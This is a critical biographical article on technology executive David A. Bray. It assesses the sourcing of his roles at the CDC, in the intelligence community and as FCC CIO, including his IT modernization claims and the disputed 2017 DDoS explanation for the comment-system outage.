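# David A. Bray: Career in Public Health Technology, Government and Policy Institutes

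## From CDC bioterrorism systems to the intelligence community, 2000–2013

David A. Bray is an American technology executive who has spent most of his career in or close to the US federal government. He ran information technology (IT) for the bioterrorism program of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), then moved into defense and intelligence work. From 2013 to 2017 he was chief information officer (CIO) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He has since led or joined several policy organizations.

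| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | CDC: fellow, then IT chief of the Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Program, later also associate director of informatics |
| 2005–2008 | PhD in information systems at Emory University; postdoctoral work at MIT and Harvard |
| 2008–2010 | Institute for Defense Analyses, with a deployment to Afghanistan in 2009 |
| From 2010 | Senior executive, Information Sharing Environment |
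| 2012–2013 | Executive director of a national commission on intelligence research |
| 2013–2017 | CIO of the FCC |
| 2017–2021 | People-Centered Internet; the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center and GeoTech Commission |
| From 2021 | LeadDoAdapt Ventures; fellowships at the Stimson Center and the Atlantic Council |

Most of these dates come from *David A. Bray*, a profile published by the National Academy of Public Administration, which he joined in 2023. Much of the record consists of similar profiles. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David A. Bray*, a podcast's guest page titled *David Bray* and a short biography from the IBM Center for The Business of Government list many of the same posts and awards in similar wording, and all of them use the phrase "turbulent environments". They probably share a source, so their agreement is weak evidence that the details are accurate.

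A few entries have firmer support. The national commission on intelligence research printed his name and title in its own *Report of the National Commission* (2013), and a library catalogue lists his dissertation. Radio World's *Bray Seeks Fresh IT Approach at FCC*, a trade-press interview, covers his arrival at the FCC but draws on an FCC biography for the earlier years. Essays that Bray wrote in 2007 cover his time at CDC. They are first-hand and fairly early, but not independent. The evidence for his duties in Afghanistan and nearly all the awards comes from the profiles.

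### The CDC bioterrorism program, 2000–2005

An attack with a pathogen may have no obvious scene, and the first sign can be a patient whose illness the doctor cannot explain. Cohen (2001), a CDC division director, began *Bioterrorism*, his testimony to Congress that October, with the need for vigilance about such illnesses. Working out what has happened requires both laboratory test results and the case reports that doctors and hospitals send to local and state health departments. Somebody has to match the two across state lines, fast enough for CDC to tell whether, for example, six patients in three cities are part of one event. This is a problem of public health informatics, the design and use of information systems in public health.

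Bray joined the program in the autumn of 2000, "first as a fellow, later as IT chief", according to *Knowledge from the bottom up* (2007), his essay for Emory University's newspaper. Later profiles tend to omit the fellowship and describe him as IT chief for the full five years. This small difference matters for the best-known story about his time there. In the essay he recalls that he was to speak to "various government officials" at 9 a.m. on September 11, 2001, about how better IT in public health laboratories could help the national response to a bioterrorism event. The first plane struck the World Trade Center at 8:46. The meeting never began, and members of his program went to an off-site command area.

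Later accounts are more specific about the audience. Jennings, in *The Director of National Intelligence Promotes Society Alumnus David Bray*, a notice from the organization behind the science fairs Bray had entered as a student, names the FBI and the CIA. *Public service is no longer just government service*, i360Gov's summary of a 2015 magazine article, also names them and adds that Bray had planned a three-year tour in government but stayed because of September 11 and the anthrax attacks. The versions are compatible, but the 2007 account is the best source for the subject of the talk because it is the earliest, is Bray's own, and is the most exact about his work, which was on laboratory systems.

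The anthrax letters, mailed in September and October 2001, tested the whole arrangement within weeks. Thousands of federal, state and local investigators took part, as Butler, Cohen and colleagues recount in *Collaboration between Public Health and Law Enforcement*, and health agencies and police worked on the same cases. CDC had not been set up for this, and GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found in *Bioterrorism* (2003) that the agency had struggled to respond to heavy demands from local and state officials while also coordinating the federal response. According to GAO, CDC afterward added an emergency operations center, better communication infrastructure, and databases of information and expertise on the agents that terrorists would most likely use.

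In 2003, the systems had to handle SARS, a new respiratory disease, and a monkeypox outbreak in the United States, neither of which was an attack. A database organized around a list of likely weapons has no entry ready for a previously undescribed disease, so staff have to change case definitions, test codes and reporting forms while reports are already coming in.

It is hard to establish how much of this was Bray's work. The profiles credit him with leading the program's technology response to all these emergencies, and he uses much the same words. But neither he nor the profiles name a system that he built, or give the number of laboratories it connected or the time it saved. GAO's list describes improvements by CDC as a whole, which nobody can fairly credit to the IT chief of one program. His awards are evidence that his superiors valued him, but not of how well the systems performed.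 Lifeboat Foundation lists an award from the Secretary of Health and Human Services in 2002 for the anthrax response, and a shared one in 2004 for SARS and monkeypox. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *David Bray*, a page from his time there as a visiting researcher, he also received the CDC Director's Award for Information Services in 2004 and then became associate director of informatics.

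### Knowledge ecosystems: the research at Emory, 2005–2008

Bray left CDC for a doctorate at Emory's business school under Benn Konsynski, a professor of information systems. He traces his research question to his CDC work. In the 2007 essay, he writes that the outbreaks had shown him how badly government connects what individuals in different units know, and that he went to business school "intent on researching this very problem". He also kept a link with the agency. On his Big Think contributor page, he describes himself as an adviser to BioPHusion, a CDC effort on early warning of avian influenza and other public health threats.

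He set out the argument most fully in *Knowledge Ecosystems* (2007), a six-page position paper. To manage employees' knowledge from the top, an organization has to find out what they know, decide which parts are worth capturing, and predict when someone will need them. In what Bray calls a hyperturbulent environment, where conditions change quickly and with little warning, nobody can make those predictions in time. His examples are September 11, the anthrax letters and Hurricane Katrina, and he uses CDC and the CIA as model organizations. He concluded that managers should stop trying to direct knowledge and instead create conditions in which people share it without being told to, which he and Konsynski called a knowledge ecosystem.

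Bray acknowledges that people in government often have good reasons to withhold information. He treats sharing as a social dilemma, in which each person does better by holding back although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A manager who is open about budgets and projects risks losing them to another division that claims the same responsibilities. If enough divisions open up at once, all of them gain, but no one wants to go first. His proposed solution draws on laboratory experiments in which people contributed more to a common good once they could communicate electronically, even when they had to pay to communicate. He infers that technology, besides making exchange possible, may also change whether people think it worthwhile.

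That is a large step from small experiments to federal agencies, and Bray labels the main part of the paper "Conjecture" and asks researchers to test it. The historical evidence is weaker than he allows. He cites GAO's anthrax review among several investigations that, in his reading, all found more than enough knowledge scattered across departments. GAO reported three general lessons from local and state officials: the value of planning and experience, communication among responders and with the public, and a strong public health infrastructure. Communication fits his thesis, but planning and infrastructure usually need someone at the top to order and pay for them beforehand.

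Investigators who know how a story ended can pick out the fragments that mattered, but employees exchanging notes freely might not have recognized them at the time. Bray opens the Emory essay with the growth of scientific publishing, from 9,000 articles in 1900 to 900,000 in 2000, as a sign that people already have more knowledge than they can use. More exchange could easily make that worse unless the ecosystem also filters well, and the position paper has little on how it would do that.

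The dissertation, *Knowledge Ecosystems*, which Bray defended in 2008, was his own attempt at a test. It consists of three studies:

- An agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated individuals follow set rules, compares top-down and bottom-up management by how accurate an organization's knowledge stays in a turbulent environment.
- A survey examines whether technology strengthens people's incentives, values and trust in one another's competence, and whether these in turn make an organization more responsive.
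- Another survey asks whether people in critical roles share what they know or protect it. It treats responsiveness and efficiency as separate outcomes, where earlier research had mostly lumped them together.

The last distinction may be the most useful idea in the set, since an agency can process routine reports efficiently and still react slowly to a strange one. In the abstract, Bray frames his claims as suggestions, gives no figures for either survey, and doesn't say which management style did better in the simulation. The Oxford Internet Institute's page goes further, saying his research "demonstrates" that knowledge may rapidly lose its relevance in turbulent environments, but the position paper treats this as a premise.

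He regularly cited Sermo, an online network where physicians exchange observations, as an example, alongside Linux and the CIA's Wikipedia-like system for sharing intelligence. Lifeboat Foundation also lists him as a strategist for Sermo from 2005 and says the role improved decision-making across US hospitals, a sweeping claim that it supports with no measurement. If that date is right, he was advising the company when he cited it in the Emory essay, which mentions no connection. In 2008 he held brief postdoctoral posts at MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence and in a Harvard program on networked government.

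### Defense work and Afghanistan, 2008–2010

In 2008 Bray returned to government work through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. As a school student, he had worked with the institute on a computer simulation of forest fires, which he entered in a national science competition.

The following year he volunteered to go to Afghanistan as a civilian. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he spent 120 days as special adviser to a brigadier general who oversaw "strategic effects" for NATO's force and the US forces there. Strategic effects is the military's term for how operations affect the wider conflict, including what the population believes about it. The podcast page describes his task as helping to "think differently" about military and humanitarian efforts. Neither source names a recommendation he made or a decision that changed because of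 it, and there may be no public record of either, since he was an adviser on a short tour in a war zone.

For the deployment, he received a NATO Service Medal and, in 2010, the Defense Department's Joint Civilian Service Commendation Award. Lifeboat calls the latter the highest-ranking joint civilian award "under the authority of combatant commanders", the officers who run US forces in a region. That means it is the highest such award these commanders can give, which may rank well below the highest joint civilian award overall.

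*Joint Staff Military and Civilian Awards Programs* (2008), the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction in force at the time, ranks the Joint Service Commendation Medal fourth among five individual service medals, above only the Achievement Medal. Heads of Joint Staff directorates could approve the lower three themselves, so the highest medal they could approve ranked third. The Superior Service Medal normally needed the approval of the Director of the Joint Staff, and the Distinguished Service Medal went to the Secretary of Defense. Civilian awards have their own criteria in a separate part of the instruction, so the military order does not establish where Bray's award ranked. The qualified claim may well be true, but it rests on the profiles alone and does not support the broader reading.

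### The Information Sharing Environment

Bray's next post, at the Information Sharing Environment, returned him to the problem of his dissertation, now across the whole government. Congress had ordered it in 2004, after the September 11 inquiries. Its standards, rules and connections let agencies find and use one another's terrorism-related information without putting it all in one database. Jennings reports that the Director of National Intelligence promoted Bray to senior executive for programs and technology there. He had strategic oversight of the technology linking defense, intelligence, homeland security, law enforcement and diplomacy, and had to protect privacy, civil liberties and classified information. According to Lifeboat, in 2010 and 2011 he also chaired the early work of a White House subcommittee on the tension between integration and civil liberties.

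The appointment was somewhat ironic, because Bray had argued that knowledge sharing cannot be managed from the top, and the program was set up by statute to bring it about. The two can be reconciled if the center only sets technical standards and leaves people to decide what to exchange, an approach roughly consistent with his theory. The notice and the profiles describe his duties but don't show whether the program worked that way under him or whether agencies shared more as a result.

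### The intelligence research commission, 2012–2013

Bray's post on the commission is his best documented of these years. Congress created the commission in November 2002, then in October 2010 declared its seats vacant and ordered new appointments. The commission was to assess whether the research and development (R&D) programs of the US intelligence agencies had the right scope, whether the money went to the right places, and which scientific fields mattered most. Of the twelve members, four were serving members of Congress and two were senior officials from the agencies under review, including the second-ranking official in national intelligence. By law, one co-chair was a Democrat and the other a Republican.

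The commission lists Bray as executive director but gives no dates for him. The National Academy of Public Administration gives a single range, 2010 to 2013, for the post and his other intelligence work, and Lifeboat says he held the job from 2010. Radio World dates it to 2012, which fits better, since the commission's first listed briefing was on February 29 of that year. Congress wanted the final report by March 31, 2013, but the briefings continued until April 16, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's list *Intelligence Related Commissions, Other Select or Special Committees and Special Reports* dates completion to May 29. The unclassified version came out that November.

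Over those fourteen months the commissioners and staff met the main intelligence agencies, the national laboratories, and outsiders as varied as Google, Merck and the New York City police commissioner's office. They reached four main findings:

- The agencies made only a limited effort to learn what rivals were planning in research, especially outside the military field. The office responsible paid too little attention to private industry abroad, where much of the progress was happening.
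- They collected information first and integrated it afterward, which lost both time and information.
- They had no joint research strategy. A decade of supporting wars had favored quick, incremental projects, and some agencies had trouble even telling the commission what they were spending on R&D.
- They wanted outside talent but kept it out with slow contracting, clearance rules and visa problems.

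The commission recommended regular assessments of foreign science to guide the research budget, and automated tools to tag and combine data from different agencies. It also wanted a single science director with a budget and a say over how agencies spent theirs, and a corps of part-time researchers from industry and universities. It set targets for the first year and asked Congress to hold hearings on progress.

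Aftergood (2013), in *US Intelligence Challenged by Foreign Technological Innovation*, briefly and neutrally described the report for the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy. The federation's board chairman, the investor Gilman Louie, was one of the commissioners. Outside readers can check little in the public version of the report. The commission cites a Czech method of weaving nanofibers, a Chinese measurement of neutrinos and the search for the Higgs boson at CERN as examples of foreign breakthroughs that were driving innovation in strategic sectors. These show that good science happens abroad, but not that American intelligence was missing anything dangerous. The commission's own observations are stronger evidence, especially that of agencies that could not readily account for their research spending.

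The commission's conclusions were not Bray's to make. Under the law, the co-chairs hired the staff director and the commission acted by majority vote of its members. The report's complaint about integrating too late and its call for data that people across agencies can discover for themselves could both have come from his dissertation, but its call for one empowered science director is at odds with it. The podcast page's claim that he "pioneered" the commission is overstated, since Congress had created it a decade earlier. His post does show that a bipartisan group of senior people trusted him to run a classified review across many agencies. The commission produced its report about two months late.

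The recommendations are difficult to follow up from outside. Congress exempted the commission from the Freedom of Information Act and required it to dissolve 120 days after submitting its report, so within months no body remained to check the first-year targets.

The profiles list three honors for 2013, the National Intelligence Exceptional Achievement Medal and two awards for federal employees, the Arthur S. Flemming Award and the Roger W. Jones Award for Executive Leadership. According to the podcast page, he received the medal for leadership and was one of two senior executives in the government to receive the Jones award. Late that year he left intelligence work for the FCC.

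## Rebuilding the FCC's computer systems, 2013–2017

The FCC licenses broadcasters, auctions radio spectrum and makes rules for the communications industry. When Bray became its CIO in late 2013, its roughly 1,750 employees depended on 207 separate IT systems. Nine permanent or acting CIOs had held the job in the previous eight years.

Leadership for Networked World's *Digital Diplomacy*, a Harvard-linked case study drawing on a talk Bray gave in 2015, says that over half of the FCC's systems were more than ten years old, as does the FCC's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget in Brief* (2015). The FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, gave Congress a lower figure of 40 percent in March 2014, according to Nextgov's *FCC seeks $13.5 million for IT modernization* (2014). Wheeler's figure is the closest in time to Bray's arrival, and more systems probably passed the ten-year mark over the following year. Many of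 the FCC's systems were so old that their vendors no longer supported them.

Contractors did most of the maintenance. Nextgov's *It's Possible to Cut Legacy Spending. Here's How FCC Did It* (2017) counts nearly 400 of them in 2013, averaging 15 years at the agency. Bray pointed out that incumbent contractors profit from legacy systems, so he could not expect them to welcome new systems.

Some in Congress thought the FCC had mismanaged its money rather than had too little of it. At a hearing of a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, *Oversight of FCC Budget and Management* (2014), chairman Greg Walden said the agency had spent more than $352 million on IT in five years. He listed a "disastrous" website redesign and an abandoned project to merge old licensing systems, both from before Bray joined the agency. Walden's total is about $70 million a year, close to the $64 million Nextgov gives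 for 2013.

### Paying for the work on a flat budget

Bray asked the chairman and the other commissioners to let him spend any savings from the FCC's legacy systems on modernization. He told the trade outlet Federal News Network in late 2017 that this was "the only way we would do it on a flat budget". He needed the support of all the commissioners because other offices might otherwise have claimed the money, and the chief financial officer at first saw him as a cost center.

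The FCC's budget was flat, at $339.8 million for general operations in both fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2015. The Benton Institute's *Federal Communications Commission Budget In Brief* gives $384.0 million for 2016, but $44.2 million of that was for a headquarters move, which leaves the same $339.8 million.

Savings were only one source of funds. Jon Wilkins, the FCC's managing director, told a House subcommittee that the agency had gathered its remaining money at the end of fiscal 2014 and received permission to move $8.75 million into IT modernization (*Testimony of Jon Wilkins*, 2015). That is about a seventh of a year's IT budget, and it arrived before the largest savings could have.

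### The consumer help desk

The first project with a clear price was the help desk, which handles public complaints about communications companies. Its system was 15 years old, and Congress was pressing the FCC to replace it. Contractors proposed building a new one on the FCC's premises, which would take up to two years. Most accounts put the estimated cost at $3.2 million, while *Digital Diplomacy* puts it at $3.4 million.

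Dustin Laun, a technician Bray had recruited from Silicon Valley, suggested renting the software instead. In software as a service, a vendor runs the program on its own machines and charges a subscription. The FCC chose Zendesk, a commercial customer-service product. FedScoop reports that the team cut one process from 17 forms to one. Laun expected colleagues to object to the unfamiliar system, so he proposed presenting the information the way it had looked before.

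The new help desk took about six months and cost about $450,000, a seventh of the lower estimate. The running costs are less certain. Radio World puts them at $100,000 a year, 84 percent less than the estimated $640,000 for an on-premises system, while *Digital Diplomacy* projects a 60 percent cut over five years.

The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the $3.2 million was an estimate for a system that nobody built, from companies that may have hoped to build it, and competition might have lowered the price. But even at half the estimate, the contractors' version would have cost more than three times as much as the replacement, which Wilkins could tell Congress in March 2015 was already in service. The project is the best-supported success of Bray's time at the FCC.

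### Operation Server Lift

The FCC also had more than 200 servers in expensive office space in downtown Washington, on a lease that ended in 2017. The team planned to turn them all off, truck them to a commercial data center and turn them back on. Building a duplicate set elsewhere, testing it and then switching over would have been safest, but Bray told The Enterprisers Project, a site for IT executives, that the FCC could not afford it.

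Preparation took more than a year and a half. In early 2014, the FCC gave its staff virtual desktops, which run on central machines, so that nobody had to maintain each PC separately. In the summer of 2015, it moved email and documents to a cloud service so that staff could keep working while the servers were off. To protect about 400 terabytes of data against a road accident, the team made a complete copy and sent the original and the copy in separate trucks by different routes. The second truck could not leave until the first had arrived.

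On the Friday before Labor Day, the team began reconnecting the servers at the data center. Thousands of cables ran between the servers, and the team had to replace about half of them because they were wrong. Radio World reports that the cabling did not match the network documentation that the data center's operator had received. One contractor had done the cabling and another had checked it. *Out of Danger*, a second case study from 2016, by Leadership for Networked World, instead attributes the problem to the documentation, which it describes as an inaccurate map for reconnecting a server.

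An inaccurate map would explain why the check failed, since a second contractor using the same map would have approved the same wrong cables. That explanation also fits Bray's remark to The Enterprisers Project that the move gave the FCC a more accurate inventory of its own systems. Neither account establishes who was responsible, and both rely largely on Bray.

The repair took 55 hours of work over the holiday weekend. Servers with the correct cables were starting up by Monday morning, September 7. The two most important systems, which handled public comments and electronic documents, were back on Tuesday, as planned. The last of the FCC's public applications returned by 8 a.m. on Thursday, September 10. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, quotes Bray soon after the move as saying that more cabling work remained.

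This was mostly a physical move, although several later accounts describe it all as a move to the cloud. Asked in Radio World's *FCC's Bray* how much of the move was physical, Bray answered "nearly all of it". The same old programs were running on largely the same machines in a different building. The FCC's 2016 budget request distinguished the "lift", which would take the servers out of headquarters, from the "shift", which would rewrite the applications, many of them too old to run on a cloud platform. The FCC asked for $9.6 million for the shift that year and asked for money for it again in its 2017 request.

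The FCC's IT team won the 2015 Cloud Computing Leadership award from AFFIRM, an association for federal IT managers. The FCC said that its cloud-based IT delivered results "in half the time at one-sixth the cost". Those are roughly the help desk's figures, and there is no sign that the rest of the modernization matched them.

### Change agents

In running the department, Bray drew on an idea he had developed at Emory, that people closest to a problem often know more than the managers above them. He set three broad goals (agility, resilience and efficiency). When the department needed new software, it was to adapt something that existed, buy it if that failed, and write it only as a last resort. Within those limits, he left specific proposals largely to the staff.

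Bray called employees who came forward with ideas "change agents". He placed a go-between, whom he called an "intrapreneur", in each of the FCC's 18 bureaus and offices to work out what it needed and agree on a plan with the IT department. Anyone with a proposal had to give him three reasons why it might work, three reasons why it might fail, and a way to reduce those risks. If the answers satisfied him, he backed the project and promised to take the criticism himself.

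Asking for the reasons against is the most useful part, because it makes it acceptable for employees to name a weakness. *Out of Danger* suggests this was necessary. When Bray put up posters for anonymous comments, some staff would only email him, because an earlier CIO had invited feedback and then lashed out at people who gave it.

Bray said that about 15 percent of the IT staff were excited about the changes when he first asked, and about 85 percent were enthusiastic by April 2015. However, he was the boss asking his own staff, and the group was changing as he asked, so some of the later enthusiasm may reflect who was still there. Nextgov reports that the number of contractors fell from 380 before the server move to about 180 in early 2017.

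The method also had limits. It fits the help desk well, since an employee proposed the idea and carried it out. But Bray and the FCC's senior leadership decided on Operation Server Lift, and it is hard to see how else an agency could have chosen to shut down 200 servers at once.

### Did legacy spending fall from 85 to 50 percent?

Bray's best-known claim is that the FCC cut the share of its IT budget going to old systems from about 85 percent to about 50. The published figures differ:

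| Source | Share in 2013 | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership for a Networked World, 2015 case | 70–80% | not given |
| Wilkins, March 2015 | "well above" 70% | not given |
| Radio World | 85% | under 50% |
| Leadership for a Networked World, 2016 case | over 85% | under 50% |
| Federal News Network, late 2017 | about 85% | about 50% |

Wilkins is the best source for the starting figure because he was answering to Congress for the FCC's budget. His wording is consistent with 80 or 85 percent but not 70. The lower figure in the 2015 case study may partly come from the government-wide average of over 70 percent, which Bray cited in *Modernizing the FCC Enterprise*, a post on his plans.

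The final figure has weaker support, because every version of it seems to come from Bray or his office, and the FCC's budget requests for these years do not break down IT spending this way. The share also seems to have stopped falling soon after the 2015 move. It was already below half then, and Bray put it at about half when he left in 2017.

If the IT budget stayed at $64 million, a fall from 85 to 50 percent would free about $22 million a year. The FCC forecast much smaller savings in its 2016 request. It expected the server move to save $2 million to $3 million by fiscal 2017, and rewriting applications to avoid another $5 million to $10 million in costs over five years.

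The loss of 200 contractors could account for much of that gap, and for all $22 million if each cost about $110,000 a year, which is plausible. But the decline in contractors began before Bray. Wilkins (2014), in an earlier *Testimony of Jon Wilkins*, said the number of contract staff across the FCC had already fallen by almost half since 2009.

The legacy share of spending can also fall without any savings. If the $8.75 million for modernization was added to the usual $64 million, that alone would have lowered the share from 85 to 75 percent for that year. Some accounts refer to "legacy" spending and others to all operations and maintenance, which would normally include subscriptions for new cloud software. No source explains how the FCC counted those subscriptions or the fees for housing its old servers in someone else's building.

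Spending only 50 percent of an IT budget on operations and maintenance would be exceptional for a federal agency. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016) found that the government as a whole spent about 75 percent in fiscal 2015, and GAO (2025) put the typical figure at about 80 percent. The help desk and the smaller contractor workforce make a substantial fall in the FCC's share likely, but Bray's own account is the only evidence for the exact size of the fall.

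The number of systems is also uncertain. The Enterprisers Project says Bray had cut the 207 systems to about 100 by the end of his first year. But Wheeler told a Senate committee in May 2015 that the FCC had 207 platforms, according to Nextgov's *Open Internet controversy could imperil FCC IT modernization* (2015). The reduction probably came later, or Wheeler was using an old count.

### Security during and after his tenure

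Bray argued that a small agency could get better security from a cloud provider than it could build for itself. Independent reviewers examined the FCC's security every year under federal law, and their reports are the best outside evidence on his department's work.

In fiscal 2016 the reviewers made 39 recommendations, 25 of them repeated from the year before, according to the FCC Office of Inspector General (2017). The next review ended its fieldwork on September 15, 2017, about a month before Bray left. The FCC Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) Fiscal Year 2017* (2017) shows a drop to 24 recommendations. The reviewers credited the agency with real improvement but still rated its security program "ineffective" overall, with weaknesses in six of the seven areas they tested.

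FCC managers told the reviewers that replacing old systems had taken so many resources that other security work had slipped, including a requirement that staff log in with identity cards. The newer systems might still be safer eventually. The managers also reported that findings had fallen by 70 percent since fiscal 2012, before Bray arrived, and that many legacy systems remained.

After the FCC's public comment system failed in May 2017, GAO examined three important systems in detail between February 2018 and September 2019. GAO's *Information Security* (2020) lists 136 recommendations. The auditors found several people sharing privileged accounts, late security patches, and software that its makers no longer supported. By November 2019 the FCC had carried out 85 of the recommendations. Its spokesman gave a figure of 94 in Axios' *FCC needs to fix its cybersecurity practices, GAO finds*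 (2020).

Bray left before this review began, and GAO warns that its results for three systems do not extend to the others. His successors are responsible for any late patch in 2019, but some of the problems were clearly older. On one system, the FCC took more than three years on average to fix nine serious weaknesses, although its own rules allowed at most 60 days. Even if it fixed the last of them just as the review ended, the typical weakness had been open since 2016 or earlier, when Bray's job included security.

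GAO also found that the FCC's contract with its cloud provider left out requirements on keeping audit records, reporting incidents and protecting system boundaries. The agency had assumed that the government's general approval program for cloud services covered them. The omission weakens Bray's case for the cloud, since an agency can rely on a provider only for the protections in its contract. Bray may not have been responsible for it, because GAO does not date the contract and the model clauses it cites were issued in December 2017, two months after he left.

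## The 2017 FCC comment-system outage and the dispute over its cause

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all online content equally. Without rules to enforce it, a provider can make one video streaming service load more slowly than another, as 5NEWS explains.

In 2017, the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, wanted to repeal the agency's net neutrality rules. The law required the FCC to first take public comments, which it collects through its Electronic Comment Filing System (ECFS). ECFS broke down on the night of May 7, after a comedian asked his audience to write in. Bray blamed a cyberattack. The FCC stood by that explanation until August 2018, when its inspector general, the agency's independent watchdog, rejected it.

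### Two broadcasts, two outages

The comedian was John Oliver, host of HBO's *Last Week Tonight*. He had also sent viewers to the FCC's website to comment on net neutrality in June 2014, when Bray had been CIO for less than a year, and ECFS crashed. According to Gizmodo's *FCC Emails Show Agency Spread Lies to Bolster Dubious DDoS Attack Claims*, the FCC under chairman Tom Wheeler attributed the crash to a surge of traffic. Gizmodo's sources said outdated software had made it worse. No official statement at the time mentioned an attack.

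On May 7, 2017, Oliver returned to the subject and asked for "five to 10 minutes of minor effort". He gave out joke web addresses that redirected to the FCC's comment site. Traffic jumped at 11:30 that night, and the trouble lasted into Monday. An FCC contractor measured a 3,116 percent increase in traffic between May 7 and May 8, to about 32 times the earlier level.

A representative of the show had emailed the FCC's media relations staff about the broadcast beforehand, but they decided not to answer, according to Federal Times' *TV host, not hackers, initiated FCC system malfunction* (2018). Nobody told the IT staff. Tony Summerlin, a contractor who advised Bray's department, later told investigators that Bray "was furious" about this. The inspector general concluded that with a warning, the IT group might have been able to limit or prevent the failure.

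### Bray's explanation

On Monday morning Bray told Pai's office that outsiders had sent heavy traffic to tie up the server. Pai's chief of staff asked whether the cause might instead be many people trying to comment at once. Bray answered that he was "99.9% confident this was external folks deliberately trying to tie-up the server". He wrote that Oliver's video had "triggered the trolls", including users of the message board 4chan. He argued that normal people cannot repeatedly file comments by hand in under a millisecond each.

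That is a good argument only if the rapid requests came from the same source. Bray later put the traffic that day at 35,000 requests a minute, or one every 1.7 milliseconds on average. Thousands of people clicking independently would produce the same spacing.

In *FCC CIO Statement on Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2017), released that day, Bray said the FCC's analysis had revealed multiple distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which deliberately flood a service with traffic from many machines to make it unavailable. He said the attackers "were not attempting to file comments themselves" but had kept the servers too busy to respond to people who were. Summerlin told investigators that he had argued extensively with Bray over the wording, especially the claim that outsiders had acted deliberately.

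Bray's versions also differ on what the attackers did. According to the public statement, they filed nothing, but in his email that morning Bray reasoned from the speed at which comments were being filed. Benton Institute's *Examining the FCC claim that DDoS attacks hit net neutrality comment system* gives a third version, a secondhand report of Bray's account of what his staff saw. In that version, staff noticed high comment volumes at around 3 a.m. and worked out that bots were creating the comments. A flood of automated comments leaves different traces from a flood of empty requests.

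### The answers to Congress

Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz wrote to Pai on May 9 asking for details. On June 15, Pai sent them answers that he said Bray had prepared. The answers described a "non-traditional DDoS attack" in which automated programs running on cloud services had supposedly overwhelmed the system's API (application programming interface), which handles requests from web pages and other programs. In an excerpt from the answers in NPSTC's *FCC*, Bray assured the senators that "the system remained secure and nothing was hacked". This was a fair point, since a DDoS attack blocks a system without breaking into it.

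House Democrats were not satisfied, and in their letter of June 26 they asked what forensic analysis had found and how the FCC had decided that the event was an attack (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017). The FCC (2017) replied on July 21 that it had explained the classification to the senators and that otherwise "the investigation is ongoing at this stage". The inspector general later found that nobody had done any analysis after the first statement.

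In the same reply, the FCC said that it had consulted the FBI and "it was agreed" that this was not a significant cyber incident under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which governs how agencies respond to such events. The FCC gave that as its reason for not calling in the Department of Homeland Security. Two FBI employees told the inspector general that the directive never came up in their conversation with the FCC's security chief, and that the FBI had made no such agreement. In his cover letters, Pai also credited the CIO with these answers. Bray was probably still CIO at the time, although Gizmodo dates his departure to June.

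That July, in response to a records request, the FCC also told Gizmodo that its staff had watched the attack but that their observations "did not result in written documentation". When Gizmodo reported this, the FCC's spokesman, Brian Hart, called such reports "categorically false". Gizmodo's *When Did Ajit Pai Know* quotes him as citing logs collected by the FCC's cloud partners as documentation. But logs only list the requests that arrived, and reporters and legislators had asked to see the analysis needed to tell whether those requests were hostile.

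### The released emails and the claim about 2014

In the spring of 2018 the FCC released more than 1,300 pages of emails to American Oversight, a watchdog group, under the Freedom of Information Act. They included off-the-record exchanges with reporters after the outage, in which Bray said a DDoS attack had also caused the 2014 crash and Wheeler had kept it quiet for fear of inspiring "copycats". A draft blog post that Bray wrote for Pai made a similar claim. Mark Wigfield, the deputy director of media relations, also told Politico that attacks had occurred in 2014, and *The Wall Street Journal* printed the claim. Bray then sent the *Journal* article to other reporters.

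Gizmodo, which published the emails that June, wrote that the FCC had "purposely misled" news organizations. The emails show what Bray and the press office told reporters, but not whether Bray believed it. The FCC had redacted all of the internal discussion of the 2017 outage, which might contain evidence of what he believed.

People who had worked on the 2014 outage contradicted him. A former security contractor said the whole security team had agreed that it was not an attack. Gigi Sohn, Wheeler's former counselor, called the cover-up story "flat out false" and said that Bray had no hard proof of an attack. Wheeler told C-SPAN that "it's hard to have a coverup for something that didn't happen" (Corbett, 2018, *Former FCC Chairman Claims Ajit Pai Lied About DDoS Attack on Net Neutrality Forum*). Corbett attributes the 2014 story to Pai, but the emails show that it came from Bray and the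 press office.

Bray then withdrew what he had said about Wheeler's role. He told Gizmodo that the worries about copycats had been his own and that he would "not ascribe them to the former Chairman". He said that "the Chairman" in his emails had meant his own work with the media relations department, which is an odd shorthand in a sentence about who decided to keep an attack secret. Gizmodo's *Least Transparent FCC Ever Goes Dark* reports that Wheeler accepted this explanation. It does not report that Bray retracted the claim that the 2014 attack took place.

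### 280 requests for every comment

Bray responded to Gizmodo's report on the emails the day it appeared. His post, excerpted in Benton Institute's *FCC's Former-CIO Responds to DDoS Attack Claims*, is his fullest defense of his 2017 judgment, though it is more cautious than his original statement. He no longer insisted on the term "denial of service" and wrote that "bot swarm" might do as well, but that "something odd was happening in May 2017".

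Bray's evidence was the high ratio of API requests to comments. The API was receiving 35,000 requests a minute, while people had filed only 90,000 comments in the first half of the day. At that rate, it would receive 25.2 million requests in 12 hours, or 280 per comment. The true ratio was probably lower, because Bray also says that the rate was still climbing around midday. But even 100 requests per comment would look strange to someone who expected each visitor to write a comment and leave. He feared that something automated was using up resources that real commenters needed.

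Crowds can produce the same ratio because one visitor can generate many API requests. A web page may send one request to load the form, another to list earlier comments, and more to count or sort them. If each visit to ECFS triggered 20 requests, 280 requests per comment would mean 14 visits per comment, which is not surprising when a television host has sent people to a joke web address and many only want to look.

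When a page hangs, people reload it, and each reload adds requests without adding a comment, which pushes the ratio up further. A system overloaded by genuine public interest will therefore show rising requests but few completed comments, the pattern Bray took for sabotage. He mentioned emails in which his team reported the rising numbers, but those would confirm only the volume of traffic, which nobody disputes.

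According to the inspector general, Bray's second reason in May 2017 was that the supposed bots came from cloud providers. This is better evidence of automation, because people rarely browse the web from a data center, but it is not evidence of hostility. The FCC invited the public to file through the API and by bulk upload, and an advocacy group that collected comments on its own site would probably have submitted them from a cloud server.

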